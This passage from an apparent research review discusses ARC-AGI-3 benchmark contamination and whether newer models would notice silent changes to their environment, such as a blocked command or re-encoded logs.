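A similar doubt applies to results on the 25 public games, because newer models may have seen those games in training, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns. Several systems now have near-perfect results on them. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026), which writes its model of each game as code, cleared all 25 with fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. ARC Prize's own scores for GPT-6 Astra are better evidence because they come from unpublished games.

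Neither AGNI nor the study of planted solutions included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of Gemini 4. These models' success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they would diagnose a blocked command better than GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.20 did, since both of those models scored close to zero on its games. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a change in the first place, because a player who is given no rules has reason to investigate from the first move. The agent that searched the re-encoded logs had less reason to investigate, because its task was familiar, its command ran without an error, and it got a count of zero errors, which is normal for a log.
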